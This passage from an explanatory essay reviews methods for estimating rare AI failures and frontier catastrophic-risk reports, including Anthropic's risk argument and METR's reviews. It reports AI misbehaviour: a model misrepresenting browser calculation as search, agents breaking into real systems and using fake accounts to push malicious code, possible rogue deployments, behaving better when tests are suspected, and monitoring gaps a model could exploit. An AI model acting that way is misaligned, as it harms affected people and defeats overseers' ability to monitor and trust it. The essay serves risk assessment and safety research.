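They also found that a harmless-looking change of wording could greatly shift the probability. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most effective of 25 rewordings. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the probability is low when someone else asks the same question in different words.

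Angell and colleagues then applied Jones and colleagues' idea, using 30% of their reworded questions to forecast the worst query in the other 70%, and reported a good match. This was an easier test than the original because the larger set was little more than twice the size of the smaller one. They split the rewordings at random, so most questions would have had versions in both sets.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events. They retrained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, corrected for the change, and tested this on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For one group of events, such as a certain token appearing in the answer, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at probabilities below 1 in 10 million,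 even counting the retraining. With 128 answers per estimate on the smaller of their two models, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the reference value.

The main danger is that the retrained copy learns only one way to produce the event, which would make the estimate too low without any sign of it in the samples. The driving simulations that left out low sun had the same problem. Yang and colleagues could look for such underestimates because they had reference values. They also measured how much repeated estimates varied for hundreds of events, which took so much sampling that their larger model had only 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

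Other researchers have avoided retraining. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly modifies whole answers and favours those closer to the event. Yang and colleagues tried this method on their events and found no examples of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes shifting computation to the partial answers that look most informative as the model generates them, and calls the field still young.

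All these methods need access to the model's internals, or at least to its probabilities. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's answers, so the researchers could include the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimated how often a random prompt leads to an extremely long answer, using as few as 200 evaluations. Their method also works in stages, which suits this behaviour because a fairly long answer is a step towards a very long one. There may be no such steps towards a behaviour that either happens or doesn't, such as deleting a database. The researchers drew their prompts from an artificial distribution and warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

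### Forecasts checked after release

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compared forecasts of a model's behaviour with what it did after public release. To make the forecasts, they took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply, and had the new model write it instead. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and after the release the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had updated the procedure since the release.

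Across three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Any forecast will correlate well if it reflects the fact that some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. A harder test is to compare the forecasts with the assumption that rates will stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better overall.

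The simulation was more useful for misbehaviour whose rate changed. When the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of the cases that could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which were correct in 54%. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

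The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, rather than to changes in what users asked. They separated the two causes by simulating GPT-5.4 again with conversations from its own release. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

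This is an unusual case in which a developer made numerical safety forecasts and then checked them against real use, but it covers fairly common misbehaviour. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, that rate would still produce 5,000 cases daily. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

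### One correct answer and sixteen

Ordinary accuracy scores can also hide common failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The researchers calculated that these five models would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16, an average of 86% of the time.

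How far the second figure falls below the first depends on how the errors are spread across questions. If a model that is 97% accurate on a single try always fails the same 3% of questions, each in a different group, it passes the other 88% of groups every time. If an equally accurate model has a 3% chance of failing on any question, its chance of 16 correct answers is 0.97¹⁶, or 61%. The leading models are closer to the first pattern. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong in all six recorded tries, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

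A small difference between models on a single try can therefore become a large one over repeated tries. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries and Gemini 4 Argon scored 94.1%, but when 16 correct answers were required, they scored 92.4% and 76.6%.

Neither figure is an error rate for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. People who tried the original question in each group got 91% right. With only six tries per question, a model that answers a question correctly every time could still have a failure rate as high as 39%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The exam can detect unreliable answers to simple questions, but it cannot show that a model fails only once in a million tries.

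### Which failures are within reach

Researchers have been able to check estimates as low as one in a billion only in small models. For harmful answers and for misbehaviour in real use, they could check only much more common failures:

| Study | Models | Rarest rate with a reference to check against | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | One to four layers | About 1 in a billion | 4.3 billion random inputs |
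| Yang and colleagues | Up to 2.6 billion parameters | About 1 in a billion | Separate estimates for each event |
| Angell and colleagues | Five open models | About 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 answers per query |
| Williams and colleagues | OpenAI's GPT-5 series | About 1 in 200,000 | Conversations after release |

The methods work best for a failure that someone has already described, that a program can recognise in a single answer, and that arises from the kinds of query in the test. One example is a model occasionally giving a known type of dangerous instruction.

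Even there, the AI judge's errors limit the estimate. If the judge wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless answers, and real failures occur once in a million answers, it will raise about ten false alarms for every real failure. Better sampling would then only give a more precise estimate of the judge's error rate. Angell and colleagues add that a capable enough misaligned model might produce harmful answers that the judge doesn't recognise.

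The probability of a failure with a hidden trigger is harder to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a program that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, so importance sampling would fail, because it has to find examples. But the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Wu and Hilton hope that methods based on activations will one day make similar estimates for language models, including a model that misbehaves only when it recognises that it is not being tested. In their experiments, though, those methods did worse than importance sampling.

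Long tasks are also a problem because small errors in the correction for sampling from an altered model compound. The analyst makes this correction by multiplying together a ratio for every token. If each ratio is off by 1% in the same direction, the product after 1,000 tokens is wrong by a factor of about 21,000. An agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software tools, may write many times that number of tokens, and each action changes its later inputs.

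OpenAI has begun to simulate such tasks by having a second model imitate the tools. It used 120,000 records of its employees' coding agents, and after improvements another model could barely distinguish the imitations from real sessions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the agent itself so that extreme-value forecasts of its worst failures are more accurate. For an agent that might do something irreversible once in ten million tasks, checking either kind of forecast by direct observation would still take tens of millions of realistic tasks.

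## Frontier AI risk reports: judging catastrophic risk before any catastrophe

Companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, also have to judge the risk of failures far worse than one bad answer. A model might secretly sabotage safety research, copy itself to computers outside its developer's control, or help someone make a biological weapon. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, so the companies have no accident record to check their predictions against.

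In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic reported a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that its models' own actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. In April 2026 it rated the risk from a new model, Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

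OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish reports that mostly compare a new model's abilities with thresholds, such as being able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards, but the comparison doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. OpenAI also looks for bad behaviour directly. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke a model into misbehaving.

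The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. They may give the estimate as a number or as a word such as "moderate".

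### How Anthropic argued for "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that the report calls Model 2. The "low" rating concerns misalignment, roughly, a model acting in ways its developers would find unethical or clearly objectionable.

Anthropic's staff listed eight routes to a catastrophe, from deliberately poor work on safety research to interference in the decisions of major governments. They also divided misalignment into kinds they already knew about, unknown kinds that would show up in many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular circumstances. For each kind, the risk is

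probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Analysts multiply in the same way along a branch of an event tree, but Anthropic uses words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers. Its argument has eight claims:

| Claim | Main support | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models probably can't misbehave skilfully in secret | Tests of whether they can reason or act without leaving traces | Trials |
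| 2. Known misalignment should do little harm | In the cases seen so far, models seem to have been trying too hard to finish a task | Experience and judgement |
| 3. Unknown, widespread misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models showed no sign of it, and neither did tests of the new ones | Experience and trials |
| 4. Unknown misalignment in particular circumstances should do little harm | Similar but weaker evidence, and doubt that the models could carry out a complicated plan | Mostly judgement |
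| 5. Safeguards would probably stop harm from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 | Tests of the monitoring, and reasoning about how a model would have to act | Trials and judgement |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to stop harm from the kind in claim 3 | Reasoning | Judgement |
| 7. The eight routes cover the danger well enough | Staff tried to think of others | Judgement |
| 8. Nobody is likely to have made a model misaligned on purpose | It would be difficult, and few people would have a motive | Judgement |

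Much of the argument depends on the first claim. Anthropic treats the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that none occurred, which is reasonable only if its models could not have hidden it. The company acknowledges that if the first claim failed, many of the others would fail too. Those claims are therefore not independent lines of defence.

Claim 5 includes a calculation in words: a misaligned model would need to make many harmful attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, the monitors would notice at least one, and the staff would then prevent the catastrophe. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one AI monitor reads the output of the most common agent software. A second also reads the prompts, but only for a quarter of the steps that might have serious effects. For some other uses, Anthropic samples 0.2% of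 the traffic.

If the sampling is random and the monitor flags every harmful attempt it reads, the chance of catching at least one of k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, where s is the share sampled. At 25%, eleven attempts give a 95% chance of detection. At 0.2%, the same chance takes about 1,500 attempts. But Anthropic concedes that a model with enough knowledge of its situation could predict some of the gaps. The monitor would never catch a model that made all its attempts in those gaps, however many it made.

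The monitors also miss things that they read. In Anthropic's tests, a second filter reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's models broke into real websites during security tests, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This delay weakens the assumption that someone would have noticed a problem, although security tests are not everyday work and so don't measure how well the monitors handle it.

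Another of the report's ratings relied on an unchecked assumption about a safeguard. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous requests, to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), these classifiers were off for 11 months in the system contractors used to rate the models' answers, affecting 133 million exchanges. Anthropic did not know this in February, when it rated the risk from such weapons as "very low". In August, it revised the February rating to "low". Like the check valves that NASA found installed backwards, the safeguard had failed without any visible effect. Anthropic found the error by checking one of the inputs to its rating, without having to wait for an attack.

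### METR's verdict

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

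Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. But their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than that the safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

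That last doubt is the problem of validation. A rating of "low" can be correct even if the method behind it would have produced the same rating for a dangerous model. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that Anthropic's method always gives "low" when the risk really is low. How much the rating should reassure the reader depends on how often the method would detect a high risk:

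| Chance that the method detects a high risk | Reader's probability of a high risk after a "low" rating |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

Nobody knows which row applies. METR's agreement with the rating doesn't help to identify it, because even a method that hardly ever detects a high risk gives the right answer while the risk is low. METR's main reason for agreeing will weaken as models become more capable, and the case for safety will then depend on the methods that METR doubts.

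Researchers can test such methods by deliberately making a model misaligned and asking people who don't know how it was misaligned to find the problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and gave it to four teams. Three teams found the goal, and the fourth, which had less access to the model, did not. Researchers would need a method to succeed on 29 such models in a row before they could say with 95% confidence that it detects at least 90% of them. Even then, misalignment that researchers planted might be easier to find than misalignment that arose by accident. The deliberately misaligned models that Anthropic cites in its risk report misbehaved quite openly.

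METR had reached a similar verdict on an earlier rating. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from AI that automates research as very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises Anthropic's reliance on a survey of 16 staff, in which it counted one blank answer as a "no". METR (2026) agreed with the rating but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, so it relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of any public report that the model had automated a whole field of research.

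By August, Anthropic had added a trial in which its models tried to diagnose technical problems that its staff had already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them. Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%, so interpreting the result depended on judgement.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low. But it thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed AI was speeding up its progress by less than that.

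Outsiders can't easily settle who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* reviewed four companies together. It concluded that their AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. Any of the companies could have withdrawn from that review without the public finding out, and METR admits that it omitted some unflattering claims partly to preserve its working relationships.

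### Tests that models recognise, and models without a record

Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. If a model suspected this in 90% of tests, then in the worst case only the other 10% would be evidence of how it normally behaves. A thousand tests without misbehaviour would then count as 100, and by the rule of three the upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour would rise from 0.3% to 3%.

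The worst case may be far from the truth, since a model can suspect a test and still act as it always does. But test results alone can't show whether suspicion changed the model's behavior. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute faced this problem when newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the same security test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explained the improvement. If training explains it, the newer models are safer, but if awareness does, the test no longer measures what it was meant to.

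Records of real use avoid this problem, but they describe earlier models. In its third claim, Anthropic argues that the new models are probably free of widespread misalignment, partly because their predecessors were and it trained them in similar ways. Waymo faces the same difficulty when it counts an old version's miles towards a new one, though a new AI model may differ from its predecessor much more than an updated version of Waymo's software does. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Mowshowitz suggests, for example, that a model that understands the consequences of being caught may not attempt sabotage until it is capable enough to expect success, so several harmless generations could precede a harmful one.

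The record also goes out of date quickly, whereas a reactor can run for decades with much the same design. Anthropic reviews a new model's risks before staff start using it widely, but most of the evidence comes from versions saved earlier in its training.

### Incidents as possible precursors

Analysts of reactor accidents had too few core melts to study, so they studied events that went part of the way to one. AI developers now have events they might use in the same way. In July 2026 an agent that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI firm, Hugging Face. OpenAI later said it would slow down developing models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

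Suppose a developer published 20 cases of its agents misbehaving over six months. Readers could not estimate how often the agents misbehaved unless the developer also disclosed how much work the agents did in that time and how thoroughly it searched for cases. If most of the cases came from the same two months, the agents might have behaved worse then, or the developer might have searched those months more thoroughly.

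The estimated rate of a rare failure can depend heavily on the choice of denominator. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes security tests in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of such tests and found three in which a model had broken into a real system, or about one in 47,000. It later found a fourth case among records that the first search had missed. It then searched 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as serious, which gives a rate of about one in 120 million.

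The second rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first only because the wider search included many runs in which a model had little or no opportunity to break into anything. Including those runs understates how often models break in when they have the opportunity.

The rate can also be very high. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, deliberately leaving internet access on and running the model without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people or organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code. The rate is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 36%, but it covers only one model in one unusual setting.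 To apply it more widely, an analyst would need to know how often models are in such a setting, just as the analysts of the Halden crews needed to know how often complications occur.

Even with a good rate of incidents, analysts would need to estimate the chance that each incident could have become a catastrophe. For 20 incidents, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.02 if that chance averaged 1 in 1,000, but 0.00002 if it averaged 1 in a million. Reactor analysts could calculate such probabilities from event trees, using failure rates for pumps and power supplies. No one has comparable data on the steps between a hacked website and a loss of human control, and people disagree about what those steps would be.

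METR (2026) has started to grade incidents by severity. Its June progress report plots them by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and how deceptive it was. This separates a harmless shortcut from a concealed break-in, but it doesn't measure how close either came to a catastrophe.

Analysts would also need complete reports. The precursor study of American reactors could use the reports that plant owners had sent to the regulator. A list of incidents that companies choose to publish, or that journalists discover, is much harder to interpret. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from the news. One entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), is about the publication of Anthropic's risk report. A company that reported its risks more openly could therefore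 add to the count without having more accidents.

### Attempts to put numbers on the risk

Some researchers have asked experts to estimate the missing probabilities. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with good records on other questions. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% per year. The median estimate was 1.5% if AI models could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problems, but only 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

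The survey included one forecast that could be checked. Most of the experts expected no model to match the virologists before 2030, but when the researchers arranged a test, OpenAI's o3 had already done so. The experts were badly wrong about how fast AI was improving. That doesn't show that they were wrong about epidemics, which is a different kind of question and will take much longer to test. Ten years without such an epidemic would favour an annual rate of 0.3% over 1.5% by a factor of only 1.13.

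SaferAI, a French non-profit, built nine models of AI-enabled cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Its researchers divided each kind of attack into steps and asked experts how an AI model with a given score on hacking tests would change the numbers. The basic calculation is

attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

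Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attacks and the chance of success, the expected damage rises to $400 million. If each of the four inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the result could easily be wrong by a factor of nine. If all four inputs are wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 81.

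The researchers used a computer to combine the experts' ranges, as Rasmussen's team did for reactors. They also had language models act as experts. If the simulated experts agree with the human ones, this shows only that the models can reproduce human opinion, which may be wrong. Ordinary cyberattacks are common enough that records could test some of the inputs, such as how often a certain kind of attack succeeds, but nobody has such records for engineered epidemics.

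Other researchers have tried to measure confidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined an argument that a model is not capable enough to give serious help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to put meaningful numbers on their confidence, although trying helped them improve the argument.

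Part of the difficulty is that small doubts add up. If a conclusion depends on eight claims all being true, and an assessor is 95% sure of each, the chance that all eight are true is 66% if they are independent. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 60% to 95%. Anthropic's eight claims don't fit this calculation exactly, because its conclusion could still hold if some of them were false. But several depend on the first, so an assessor would also have to estimate how far to trust those if the first were false, and there is little evidence for that.

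### Whether the numbers help

The SaferAI researchers argue that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, which ratings in words do not. The reactions to Anthropic's report support this argument. Mowshowitz was inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium", while METR accepted "low". He points out that nobody has strictly defined these words, so a reader can't tell whether he and METR disagree about the danger or only about what to call it. If one had said 1 in 100 per year and the other 1 in 10,000, the disagreement would be clear, even if both numbers were poor estimates.

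A numerical estimate can also look more precise than the evidence allows. Anthropic writes that the probabilities for automated research are hard to assess and that its staff have no consensus on them. If it published an average of their guesses, people could repeat the number without the doubts, as NASA's managers did with 1 in 100,000. Companies would have a reason to prefer assumptions that gave a low figure. For misalignment, a deeper objection is that a misaligned model, unlike a pump, might wait until nobody is watching before it fails, so its failure rate in earlier use could be a poor guide to what it does later.

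That objection applies equally to treating past behaviour as a random sample and to a rating of "low" that relies on past behaviour. Assessors can still express doubt about a model's intentions as a probability, as nuclear assessors do with their doubt about software. If they leave out the number, the doubt remains, and it is harder to check whether the conclusion follows from it.

The numbers easiest to defend describe parts of the argument that researchers can test, such as the share of planted sabotage that monitors catch, or the number of break-ins per million hours of agents' work with internet access. If Anthropic had published the share of its traffic that the bioweapon classifiers covered, someone would have had to measure it and might have found the gap sooner. A figure for the whole risk of catastrophe is much harder to support. People make three claims for PRA, and only the weakest,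 that it does some good, is plausible for such a figure today.

A rough figure could still be enough for a decision if it were far from the limit, as with the ammonia store. But the EU code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, so even a company with a good estimate would be comparing it with a limit it had set itself.
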